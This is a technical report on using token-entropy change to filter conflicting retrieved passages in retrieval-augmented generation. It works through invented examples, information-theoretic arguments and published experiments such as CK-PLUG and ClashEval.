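# Using Token-Level Entropy to Filter Conflicting Retrieved Passages Before a Language Model Answers

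## Retrieved passages, conflicts and measures of a model's uncertainty

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages that look relevant to a question from a collection of documents, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the question and those passages. This lets the model use information newer than its training data, since the collection can grow every day. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of RAG.

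Retrieved passages often conflict with each other or with what the language model learned in training. Some systems address this by filtering the passages. They run the model on each passage separately, measure how much the passage changes the probabilities of the words in the answer, and use that change to decide which passages to include in the final prompt. This is meant to make answers more factual than they would be if every passage were included.

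### Where a filter sits

A typical pipeline first runs a retriever over the whole collection. The retriever has to be fast because the collection can be very large. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each in its tests. A slower reranker then sorts the retrieved passages by relevance. Truncation cuts the sorted list to a budget, say the top five passages, and the generator answers from those. Plain RAG, the baseline for every comparison that follows, puts the top retrieved passages into the prompt with no further filtering.

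Passages sorted by relevance can still contradict each other. A page with last decade's figure is as relevant to the question as a page with this year's, and both can rank in the top five.

Song and colleagues replace the reranker with their filter. The generator answers the question once with no passage and once with each candidate, so scoring twenty candidates requires twenty-one short runs. The filter sorts the candidates by the resulting score, drops those on the wrong side of a threshold, and sends the rest to the usual truncation step. If only two of the twenty remain, the prompt contains only those two, even if the budget had room for five. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) filters later, after turning the retrieved text into a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. It extracts chains of linked facts relevant to the question and scores each chain as if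 it were a passage.

### Memory conflict and passage conflict

A memory conflict arises when a passage contradicts the generator's stored (or "parametric") knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, give an example in which a model names Manchester United's stadium as "Wembley Stadium" but the retrieved passage gives "Old Trafford". The passage is right in this case, but passages can also be wrong. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, trace memory conflicts mainly to outdated training data and misinformation in the retrieved text, which call for opposite remedies. They also describe conflicts within the model's own memory, where rewording a question changes the answer, so stored knowledge is a less reliable reference point than the name suggests.

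A passage conflict is a contradiction between two retrieved passages. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for the recommended intake of vitamin D, which may return a 2010 guideline of 400 IU and a 2020 guideline of 600–800 IU. The paper divides conflicts into factual conflicts, where the passages make contradictory claims, temporal conflicts, where they describe different periods, as in the vitamin D example, and conflicts of opinion.

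The right way to answer depends on the kind of conflict. Cattan and colleagues defined the appropriate response to each kind, using a somewhat finer scheme, and had expert annotators apply the scheme to the search results for 458 queries. If some sources are merely outdated, as with counts of known exoplanets, the answer should follow the most recent one. If a source is wrong, as with a page that gives the wrong release date for a television season, the answer should ignore it. If sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the answer should present the disagreement neutrally. Some sources only appear to contradict each other. A search for when Toyota "first came" returns 1933, 1937 and 1955, each correct for a different event in the company's history, and the answer should combine them.

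A filter can only drop passages. This suits outdated or false sources but does harm in other conflicts, where it removes one side of a real debate or one part of a composite answer. Of the 297 queries that the annotators marked as conflicting, 62 involved outdated information and 5 involved misinformation, so discarding a source was the recommended course in fewer than a quarter. The team chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so ordinary search traffic may look different. It is also hard to identify the type of conflict before filtering. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, ran eleven specialised classifiers on the same benchmark and got between 50.0% and 67.0% of the types right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current general model, reached 70.0%.

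If two passages give incompatible answers and the generator has a stored answer, that answer can agree with at most one of them, so every such passage conflict includes at least one memory conflict. A filter that tests passages one at a time can react to a passage conflict only through these memory conflicts, because it compares each passage with the generator's state before reading it and never compares the passages with each other.

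### Log-probabilities and token entropy

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.90 has a log-probability of −0.11, and one with probability 0.02 has −3.91. Programs use logarithms because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, whereas log-probabilities can be added.

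A log-probability describes one token. Token entropy describes the whole spread of possible next tokens, and the standard formula, due to Claude Shannon, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all candidates are equally likely.

Suppose that only four tokens can begin the answer to the stadium question. The numbers in this example are invented. A generator given a passage about Old Trafford might produce the sharp distribution, while one with no relevant information might produce the flat one.

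| First token | Sharp: p | Sharp: −p log₂ p | Flat: p | Flat: −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 | 0.137 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Wembley | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Anfield | 0.03 | 0.152 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Emirates | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.618 | 1.00 | 2.000 |

The sharp distribution has an entropy of about 0.62 bits and the flat one exactly 2 bits. Swapping the first two rows of the sharp distribution, so that "Wembley" gets 0.90 and "Old" gets 0.05, doesn't change its entropy, because the formula uses only the sizes of the probabilities and not which token has each one.

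### From one token to a whole answer

An answer usually has several tokens, so a filter has to combine their entropies into one number. Liu and colleagues and Song and colleagues take the mean across positions, so that answers do not score as more uncertain just because they are long. Suppose the stadium answer, "Old Trafford", takes three tokens, with entropies of 2.00, 0.05 and 0.01 bits when the generator has no passage. The last two are low because the rest of the name is nearly certain once the generator has produced "Old". The mean is 0.69 bits. If a passage lowers the first entropy to 0.62 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean falls to 0.23.

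So the mean dilutes the entropy at the one step that in effect determined the generator's answer, and it would do so more if the generator had written a full sentence around the name. One remedy is to measure entropy at a single token. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), which studies tissue images rather than retrieval, uses only the first token of the answer that carries content. Another remedy is to fix the possible answers in advance. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ask yes/no questions about health and compute the entropy over only the tokens YES and NO, which caps it at one bit.

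In practice the sum rarely runs over the full vocabulary, because the interfaces to commercial models return only the few most likely tokens at each step. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gave the limit as five alternatives, and *Jev in Medicine* (2026) met the same limit with the much newer GPT-6 Sol. Systems therefore compute a top-K entropy over the K most likely tokens. Song and colleagues take K = 128, rescale those 128 probabilities to sum to one, and divide the entropy by log K so that every score falls between 0 and 1. (For the four-token example the divisor is log₂ 4 = 2, and the scores are 0.31 and 1.00.) They stop each test run after 32 tokens and always take the most likely token, so that repeated runs give the same score. They argue for a moderate K because a very small one makes the score unstable whenever two leading tokens are nearly tied, and a very large one adds noise from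 many improbable tokens.

A small K also discards information. A generator that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 6.64 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over five has an entropy of 2.32 bits, but the top-5 entropy with rescaled probabilities is 2.32 bits for both. Liu and colleagues use ten candidates and report bits without dividing by log K, so their scores can reach log₂ 10, or 3.32, while those of Song and colleagues have a maximum of 1. A threshold set for one system therefore does not apply to the other.

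### The entropy change and its sign

The entropy change of a passage is the token entropy of the answer with the passage minus the token entropy of the answer without it:

ΔH = H(with passage) − H(without passage)

ΔH is positive when the passage made the generator less certain and negative when it made the generator more certain. In the stadium example, ΔH is 0.23 − 0.69 = −0.46 bits. The rest of this report follows Liu and colleagues' sign convention.

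Other papers reverse the subtraction. Song and colleagues define "information gain" as the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it, so the passage about Old Trafford would have a positive gain. "Confidence gain" in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) has the same reversed sign, but that paper's method computes it at each token while the generator is writing. Where the gain is negative, the method adjusts that token's probabilities; it drops no passages. The filters of Song and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues instead compare averages over two separately written answers, which may differ in length and content.

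The sign deserves this much care because the filters themselves disagree on which sign marks a passage worth keeping.

### Measures with similar names

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same question, group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer, whereas entropy over exact wordings would treat them as two.

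Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention weights across the input tokens. These weights set how much each input token contributes to the processing of another. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *BEE-RAG* that attention entropy tends to grow as the retrieved text gets longer.

The perplexity of a passage measures how improbable its wording is under the model, regardless of the question. Some defences use it to detect text that an attacker has planted in the collection. *Parameters vs. Context*, however, uses "perplexity" for what this report calls token entropy.

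### Judging confidence and judging answers

Low entropy is a form of confidence, and one common way to check whether confidence is reliable is to measure calibration, the match between confidence and the share of right answers. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Han and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more answers.

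AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing while 1 is perfect separation. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy over exact wordings, both better than guessing but far from reliable.

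A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft's Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and a calibration error of 0.331 on medical questions. It was far too confident overall, but its right answers still tended to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. For a filter, ranking probably matters more than calibration. If a generator is overconfident by about the same amount on every passage, shifting the threshold can correct for it, but no threshold can fix a score that ranks bad passages above good ones.

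An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passages, whether or not they are true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the facts. The two coincide when the passages are correct, so they are easy to confuse. Han and colleagues separated them by giving six models a single document that contradicted the true answer to a yes/no health question. The models' average accuracy was 82.4% without any document and 42.5% with the misleading one. Because a wrong answer to a yes/no question is the answer the misleading document supports, 57.5% of the answers were faithful but false.

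## What an entropy change can and cannot reveal in theory

Suppose the stadium question has only two possible answers, and that before reading anything the generator gives "Old Trafford" a probability of 0.6 and "Wembley" 0.4 (the numbers in this example are again invented). Its entropy is 0.97 bits. Passage A names Old Trafford and changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. Passage B names Wembley and changes them to 0.05 and 0.95. Either passage reduces the entropy to 0.29 bits, so both have an entropy change of −0.68 bits even though one of them is false.

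### The conditioning theorem

The case for rewarding certainty starts from a theorem of information theory: on average, an observation never raises entropy. The average runs over everything the observer might have seen and weights each possibility by its probability:

Σⱼ p(passage j) · H(answer | passage j) ≤ H(answer)

If the retriever can return only passage A, which raises the generator's probability for one of two answers from 0.6 to 0.95, or passage B, which lowers it to 0.05, the generator has to assign A a probability of 0.61. Only that weighting of 0.95 and 0.05 averages to the original 0.6. The average entropy after reading is 0.29 bits, down from 0.97.

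A single observation can raise entropy. *Inference*, a chapter of Paul Penfield's 2004 MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a genetic test for Huntington's disease, with assumed error rates of 2% for people without the gene and 1% for carriers. Someone with no family history has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying the gene, which is an entropy of 0.0015 bits. A positive result raises the chance to about 0.5% and the entropy to 0.045 bits, thirty times as much. But positive results are rare, and the average entropy over both results is 0.0009 bits, lower than before the test.

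A passage can also raise the entropy of a generator that starts out confident. At 0.95/0.05 the entropy is 0.29 bits, so a passage that moves the generator to 0.5/0.5 raises it by 0.71 bits. The theorem allows this as long as such passages are uncommon. If one passage in ten left the generator at 0.5/0.5 and the other nine made it certain of its first answer, the probability of that answer would average 0.95, its starting value, and the entropy would average 0.10 bits. With a starting probability of 0.95, at most one passage in ten can move the generator to 0.5/0.5.

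*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the entropy reduction from one result the pointwise information gain, which can be negative. It calls the average over possible results the expected information gain, which is never negative. The statistician Dennis Lindley drew the same distinction for scientific experiments, where the average matters for planning (Gureckis Lab, *A Note About Negative Information*, 2021). Yu and colleagues study search agents, which must choose a query before seeing what it returns, so the average is the right target there too. A filter already has the passage, so its score is pointwise and the theorem does not cover it.

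Expected information gain can also be written as an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities moved rather than how concentrated they became. KL divergence and entropy reduction have the same average but differ for individual passages. Passage A moves the generator's probabilities by 0.48 bits, and passage B moves them by 1.01 bits, more than A because it overturns the leading answer. Weighted by 0.61 and 0.39, these average 0.68 bits, the same as the expected entropy reduction. The entropy change alone does not distinguish A from B. If a passage moves the generator from 0.95/0.05 to 0.05/0.95, the answer reverses completely but the entropy change is zero.

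### Whether language models meet the assumption

The theorem holds for an observer with coherent beliefs, whose probability before reading equals its expected probability after reading. Ordinary training does not enforce this. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that language models given example data in the prompt violated a closely related requirement, the martingale property. Under this property, a forecast should not drift in a predictable direction as more data of the same kind arrives. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

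Newer models do better, at least under favourable conditions. Atkinson (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier models for the probability of a claim and, in separate conversations, for the component probabilities needed to compute it. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the computed ones by less than two percentage points on average. Four of the seven models still showed some incoherence that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, including GPT-6.1 Sol, where it was small. The gaps were close to zero on synthetic questions that stated every probability and so required only calculation. For several models, they were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, which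 is closer to what a retriever returns.

Potash's models reasoned before they gave a probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule without reasoning, and that reasoning together with the ability to run code largely corrects this. Filters work closer to the condition without reasoning, because they read token probabilities from short runs, such as those of Song and colleagues, that leave little room for it.

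An irrelevant passage should leave a coherent reader's entropy unchanged. Soudani and colleagues gave two older models deliberately irrelevant documents and estimated entropy from ten sampled answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, entropy still fell, from 1.29 to 1.11 for Llama 2 and from 1.51 to 0.94 for Mistral. If token entropy behaves the same way, a small drop may mean only that the prompt contained some text, and zero is not a natural threshold.

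### Opposite rules from the same number

Song and colleagues assume that good evidence makes the generator more concentrated on its answer. A filter based on that assumption keeps both A and B, since each lowers the entropy by 0.68 bits, and the generator receives the contradiction as in plain RAG. The reverse rule, which keeps only passages that raise entropy, drops both and leaves the generator with its original 0.6/0.4 split.

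The starting entropy also limits how much a passage can change it. With two possible answers, entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so if it starts at 0.97 bits, even a very misleading passage can raise it by at most 0.03, and if it starts at 0.29, even a very good passage can lower it by at most 0.29. A fixed rule that keeps only passages that lower entropy by at least 0.4 bits, for example, would therefore reject every passage in the second case, including those that confirm a correct answer. A large increase in entropy can occur only when the generator starts out confident, which is where the two rules disagree.

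The same change of +0.71 could come from a true passage or a false one. The generator might have given Wembley a probability of 0.95 before a true passage about Old Trafford brought the two answers to 0.5 each. Or it might have given Old Trafford 0.95 before a false passage about Wembley did the same. The entropies are identical in both cases, but the filter should drop only the false passage.

Song and colleagues drop passages that raise the generator's entropy. This assumes that a confident answer from the model's memory is more reliable than a passage that contradicts it. TruthfulRAG, designed by Liu and colleagues, keeps such passages on the opposite assumption, that retrieved text corrects outdated or mistaken memory.

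A short calculation shows what decides between them. Let m be the share of such confident stored answers that are right and s the share of passages that are right, and suppose that their errors are independent. With two possible answers, memory and passage conflict only when exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the passage are

s(1 − m) : m(1 − s)

which favour the passage exactly when s is greater than m. If the stored answers are 95% reliable and the passages 90%, the passage is right in about 32% of conflicts, and dropping it is the better bet. If the stored answers are only 60% reliable, perhaps because the facts have changed since training, the passage is right in 86%. The entropy change contains neither quantity. A well-calibrated generator's starting confidence would at least be an estimate of m, but its probabilities contain no independent measure of s. And where memory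 and passage share the same error, there is no conflict for either rule to work on: the entropy tends to fall, and a filter that rewards certainty keeps the false passage.

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a passage is added, explicitly assuming that the passage is true and contains no contradictions. Uncertainty should fall when the passage supports the generator's answer. It should rise when the generator keeps an answer that the passage contradicts, or when it switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Under these axioms, a rise therefore indicates a problem with the answer, not the passage. In their tests of Llama 2 on PopQA, average uncertainty fell on all seven measures in the cases where the axioms require a rise, though not every fall was statistically significant.

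### A measure that registers disagreement between passages

A measure of passage conflict has to compare the distributions themselves. Average the distributions for A and B, and the result is 0.5/0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Average their entropies instead, and the result is 0.29. The difference, 0.71 bits, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average distribution) − average of the H's

It matches the +0.71 above only because both are 1.00 minus 0.29. The table applies the formula to different pairs that include A, and to a pair of vague passages.

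| Passages | Average distribution | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50/0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A and another passage like it | 0.95/0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| A and one that leaves the generator at 0.6/0.4 | 0.775/0.225 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Two vague ones that each lead to 0.5/0.5 | 0.50/0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first and last rows have the same average distribution, but the uncertainty in the first comes from disagreement between confident readings, while in the last each reading is itself uncertain. The divergence is never negative, for the same reason that conditioning lowers entropy on average. Here this holds even if the generator is not coherent, because the filter computes the average of the readings and uses it as the belief before reading, so the two are equal by construction.

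The divergence is symmetric, so it can show that A and B disagree but not which one to drop. With three or more passages, it can identify an outlier, because it is the average of the KL divergences of each passage's distribution from the overall average distribution. For two passages like A and one like B, those KL divergences are 0.38 bits for each A and 1.18 bits for B. Dropping the outlier assumes that the majority is right, which fails if several pages copied the same error. The divergence would also be high for the Toyota dates in Cattan and colleagues' benchmark, even though the dates are all correct and belong together in the answer.

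Several recent systems use the divergence, though not between passages. *CUSP* (2026) applies it to the answers of several models, grouped by meaning as in semantic entropy. Two others measure memory conflict by computing the divergence at each token between the generator with the retrieved context and the generator without it. *When Context Misleads* (2026) adjusts the token probabilities more strongly as the divergence grows. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) treats low divergence as a sign that the context changes nothing. It falls back on the model's own distribution only if the leading token also has a clear margin, because two distributions can agree when both are uncertain, as in the table's last row.

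Other work compares individual passages without using the divergence. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) gives a person or a model the question with one passage at a time and counts a conflict whenever the answers differ. This yes/no test detects the conflict between A and B, but it would also count a conflict when a generator goes from 0.51/0.49 with one passage to 0.49/0.51 with another, where the divergence is only 0.0003 bits. Laradji (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, runs the model on each document separately to handle conflicts between them. His method favours the document that appears sufficient to answer the question and supports a confident next token. A and B would tie if the method used only next-token confidence.

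No published filter seems to compute the divergence between the generator's predictions from separately read passages. This would take few or no extra runs, because the filters described so far already run the generator once per passage. The runs are directly comparable at the first token of the answer. After that, they may have produced different words, so a filter would have to compare whole answers by meaning, as *CUSP* does, or make every run continue from the same text.

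### Formal accounts of help and harm

Pointwise mutual information does distinguish passage A from passage B, but computing it requires the correct answer. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) defines it for retrieved text as the logarithm of a ratio, the correct answer's probability with the text divided by its probability without the text. In base 2, passage A scores log₂(0.95/0.6) = +0.66 bits and passage B scores log₂(0.05/0.6) = −3.58 bits. A benchmark has an answer key for this calculation, but a live system has to use something it can observe instead, such as entropy.

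Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to predict the effect of retrieval without reference answers. They model the next token as a blend of two distributions, one from the retrieved text and one from the model's stored knowledge, and derive a benefit term and a detriment term, both KL divergences. The benefit is large when the retrieved text differs greatly from what the model would have predicted from its own knowledge, and so adds something new. The detriment is large when the text still differs greatly from the model's predictions after the model has picked up its topic, which they interpret as confident prior knowledge keeping the model from following the text.

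Neither term is directly observable, so the theory compares distances instead. Retrieval helps if the output with retrieval is closer to the retrieved text's distribution than to the output without retrieval, and harms if it is closer to the output without retrieval. The paper's method, Tok-RAG, runs the model with and without retrieval and uses this test to pick a token wherever the two outputs disagree.

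The link between these terms and truth is an assumption. Text that is far from the model's knowledge is a benefit only if the text is correct, and resistance to it signals harm only if the model is correct. If the generator's output fully followed a false passage, it would be close to the retrieved text, and the test would count the passage as helpful.

In the same paper, Xu, Pang and colleagues tested the entropy comparison directly. They collected tokens that a model predicted correctly only with retrieval or only without it, and measured how well different signals separated the two groups. Comparing entropy with and without retrieval gave an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.74 across three models and four datasets, so lower entropy tended to accompany better predictions, though sometimes only slightly more often than chance. Tok-RAG scored higher in all twelve combinations, by 0.4 to 8.2 points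 on a 100-point scale. The models were small and dated from 2022 and 2023. The passages came from Wikipedia, where most text is true, so greater certainty after retrieval ought to be a good sign.

### Entropic Claim Resolution

Di Gioia (2026), in *Entropic Claim Resolution*, published in March, uses the expected gain rather than the pointwise one. The system splits the retrieved text into single claims and draws up a list of mutually exclusive candidate answers, all equally likely at first. It then repeatedly picks the claim whose verification should lower the entropy over the candidates most:

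EER(c) = H(A | claims checked so far) − E[H(A | those claims and the verdict on c)]

Here A is the answer, and E is the average over the two possible verdicts on claim c, true or false. After each check, the system updates the probabilities of the candidate answers by Bayes' rule. It stops when the entropy is at most 0.3 bits and the checked claims contain no explicit contradiction. If it runs out of claims or budget first, it returns the competing answers with their probabilities.

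This is a sound use of the theorem, because the system chooses a claim before it has the verdict. The implementation, however, replaces the expectation with a score that is easier to compute. It adds up the probability of the candidates that cite the claim, subtracts the probability of those that do not, and multiplies the absolute difference by the current entropy and by a confidence value. Suppose the two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and confidence is full. Verifying a claim that only the Old Trafford candidate cites might settle the question, but that claim scores just 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.19. A claim that both candidates cite scores 0.97, although it cannot help to choose between them. The formula would rank these two claims in the opposite order. Di Gioia defends the preference for lopsided splits as a deliberate choice that makes the system converge quickly on a small budget.

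Di Gioia tested the system on 80 templated questions about business tables, each with three candidate answers. The system lowered the entropy from 1.58 bits to 0.21 with five claims, while five randomly chosen claims lowered it to 1.24. This shows that the system became more certain, not that its answers were right. When Di Gioia measured accuracy, choosing claims by entropy was clearly better than choosing at random but no better than plain RAG, which selects them by relevance. On 300 HotpotQA-style questions, which require combining facts from several documents, answers exactly matched the reference in 29.7% of cases with the entropy rule, 31.3% with selection by relevance and 20.7% with random selection. When 40% of the claims were replaced with unrelated ones, the figures were 16.3% for the entropy rule and 16.7% for selection by relevance.

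A further test planted explicit contradictions among the claims for the same 300 questions. It ran offline with simple stand-ins for the language model, and almost no answers were right under any method, so it can only show when the system stops. With the entropy score alone, the system stopped after about five claims at 0.23 bits, whether the planted contradictions were absent, moderate or numerous. The full version adds a term that gives extra weight to any claim that negates one already checked. This term looks for a claim and its negation directly and does not use entropy. With it, the system found an unresolved contradiction in every question with planted ones and did not settle on a single answer.

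## Experiments where a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge

A filter based on the entropy change can react to a false passage only if a conflict with the model's stored knowledge affects that change. *Parameters vs. Context*, from March 2025, looked for this effect at the token where the answer appears. It tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and paired the questions with two kinds of passage. The supporting passages were factual text from the retriever. In the conflicting passages, the right answer was replaced with a random one of the same type, so that an article on the Habsburg Empire placed the empire's capital in Montreal.

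Most tokens in an answer carry no information about a conflict between the passage and the model's stored knowledge. If a passage puts London in France, only the last word of "London is located in England" shows that the model answered from memory. The team's program therefore searched each answer for a token that matched either the true answer or the false one, and recorded the entropy there. This avoids the dilution from averaging over the whole answer, but it requires both candidate answers in advance, and a filter in a live system does not have them.

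Conflicting passages tended to raise the entropy, and supporting ones clearly lowered it. In two of the four models, the rise was weak, and the two kinds of passage differed mainly because supporting passages lowered entropy so much. For those models, the best threshold for the change in entropy would probably be below zero.

Other work confirms the part of this result about supporting passages. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhang and Kao, 2025) uses the fall in semantic entropy as a confidence score. On five question sets and two models, this score alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. The experiments included only questions that the passage could answer, so they did not test the score on false passages.

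### CK-PLUG's dial between passage and memory

The method in *Parameters vs. Context*, called CK-PLUG, repeats the measurement while the model writes. At each step it computes two distributions for the next token, one with the retrieved text and one without, both continuing from the words written so far. If the entropy is higher with the text, CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict and gives each leading candidate a new score:

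score = α · log p(without) + (1 − α) · [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The first term is the model's memory, and the bracket isolates what the retrieved text added. CK-PLUG then converts the scores back into probabilities. The user sets α between 0 and 1. Collecting the terms shows what the dial does:

score = (1 − α) · log p(with) + (2α − 1) · log p(without)

At α = 0.5 the memory term disappears, and the candidates rank as they did when the model was given the passage. A higher probability from memory raises a candidate's score when α is above 0.5 and lowers it when α is below 0.5. In the earlier example, the generator gives "Old Trafford" a probability of 0.95 from memory and 0.5 after a false passage about Wembley. The entropy rises by 0.71 bits, so CK-PLUG adjusts the probabilities. Setting α to 1 restores Old Trafford to 0.95, and setting it to 0 gives Wembley 0.95.

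The team tested CK-PLUG's α setting on the altered passages and reported the memory share, which is the percentage of answers that matched the model's memory out of those that matched either its memory or the passage. For Llama 3 8B, the memory share was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. The other three models had similar ranges.

The results at α = 1 also show roughly how many conflicts the entropy test misses. At that setting a flagged token comes from memory alone, yet Llama 3 still gave the passage's false answer to 22.5% of the questions, down from 43.9%. Across the four models, 41% to 60% of the original rate of false answers remained. The test probably missed many of these conflicts because the model assigned the false answer a high probability, so its entropy did not rise.

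The test is still useful for choosing which tokens to adjust. When the team adjusted every token instead of only the flagged ones, Llama 3 often produced neither the true answer nor the passage's. The share of answers containing one of the two fell from 83.7% to 53.8% at α = 0, but stayed at 82.4% with the test. An appendix lists stricter thresholds for each model, but as printed they would require an entropy below zero, so the exact rule behind these figures is uncertain.

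### Detecting a conflict and choosing a side

CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets α from the two entropies:

α = H(with) / [H(without) + H(with)]

Since the method acts only when H(with) is the larger entropy, this α is always above 0.5. The automatic mode therefore shifts the answer towards the model's memory in every conflict it detects. In the stadium example, α is 0.78 and Old Trafford gets a final probability of 0.84. If the model's memory had instead given Wembley a probability of 0.95 and the passage about Old Trafford were true, the same arithmetic would give Wembley 0.84. Like the filters, the automatic mode can detect a conflict but can't determine which side is right.

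The assumption usually helped slightly on ordinary questions. The team ran the automatic mode with ten Wikipedia passages per question on six tasks, including question answering, fact verification and dialogue, with 1,000 examples each. It did better than plain RAG in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task and worse in four. On the four tasks scored by accuracy, the average gain was 1.3 points. The largest was 6.4 points, for Llama 2 on fact verification, and the gains on Natural Questions ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points. An accuracy near 45% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the individual gains are too small to rely on, although most of the differences are positive.

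*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) uses a different kind of detector, in which a model writes down what is in the context, what is in its own memory and whether the two disagree. The paper's Qwen and Llama models reported a conflict in 12.7% and 14.2% of the cases where the context was right. Answering from memory is not safe even when the context is wrong. In one class of wrong contexts where the models reported a conflict, the answer from memory was correct in 63.6% of cases for Qwen and 43.8% for Llama.

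An earlier experiment, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), tried to choose between the model's own answer and the passage's by comparing probabilities. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the answer in the accompanying text by varying amounts, for example changing a dose to a tenth of the true figure or ten times as much. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer in 60.8% of cases, and Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so in 31.3%. The models followed the passage less often when the alteration was extreme than when it was subtle, and less often when their original answer had a high token probability. In the domain where probability had the strongest effect, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the rate of following the passage by 4.5 points.

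Wu and colleagues then had each model answer with and without the passage and kept the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, counting only cases where the model or the passage was right. But probabilities were concentrated at the high end whenever the prompt contained a passage, which skewed the comparison. The team corrected for this by comparing each answer's percentile among answers produced under the same condition, which raised accuracy to 75.4%.

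With the correction, the share of cases where GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Replacing answers with the model's own at random until that share was also 8.5% gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the probabilities did help to choose between the passage's answer and the model's own. The benchmark contains more false passages than ordinary retrieval would, which favours any method that falls back on the model's own answer. Of these results, the inflation is the one that applies to filters, and it is another reason not to set the threshold at zero.

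### Five axioms and seven measures

Soudani and colleagues ran ordinary retrieval, grouped the questions by how retrieval affected the answer, and checked each group against their five axioms. They tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. They used passages from three retrieval systems and, for comparison, a known correct passage and a random irrelevant one.

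Predictive entropy is the closest of the seven uncertainty measures to token entropy. It averages the negative log-probabilities of ten sampled answers. It uses natural logarithms, so its values are not comparable with values in bits. The table gives Llama 2's predictive entropy before and after adding a passage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The passages in the first four rows came from Contriever, a neural retriever.

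| What happened to the answer | Uncertainty should | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right; passage supports it | fall | 1.54 → 1.22* | 0.72 → 0.74* | 0.74 → 0.41* |
| Stayed wrong; passage contradicts it | rise | 2.23 → 2.15 | 1.53 → 1.44 | 0.82 → 0.59 |
| Changed from wrong to right | fall | 1.99 → 0.94* | 1.41 → 0.70* | 1.42 → 0.30* |
| Changed from right to wrong | rise | 1.62 → 1.64 | 0.89 → 1.36* | 1.01 → 0.56 |
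| Stayed the same; passage irrelevant | stay the same | 2.07 → 2.25* | 0.87 → 1.16* | 0.90 → 0.91* |

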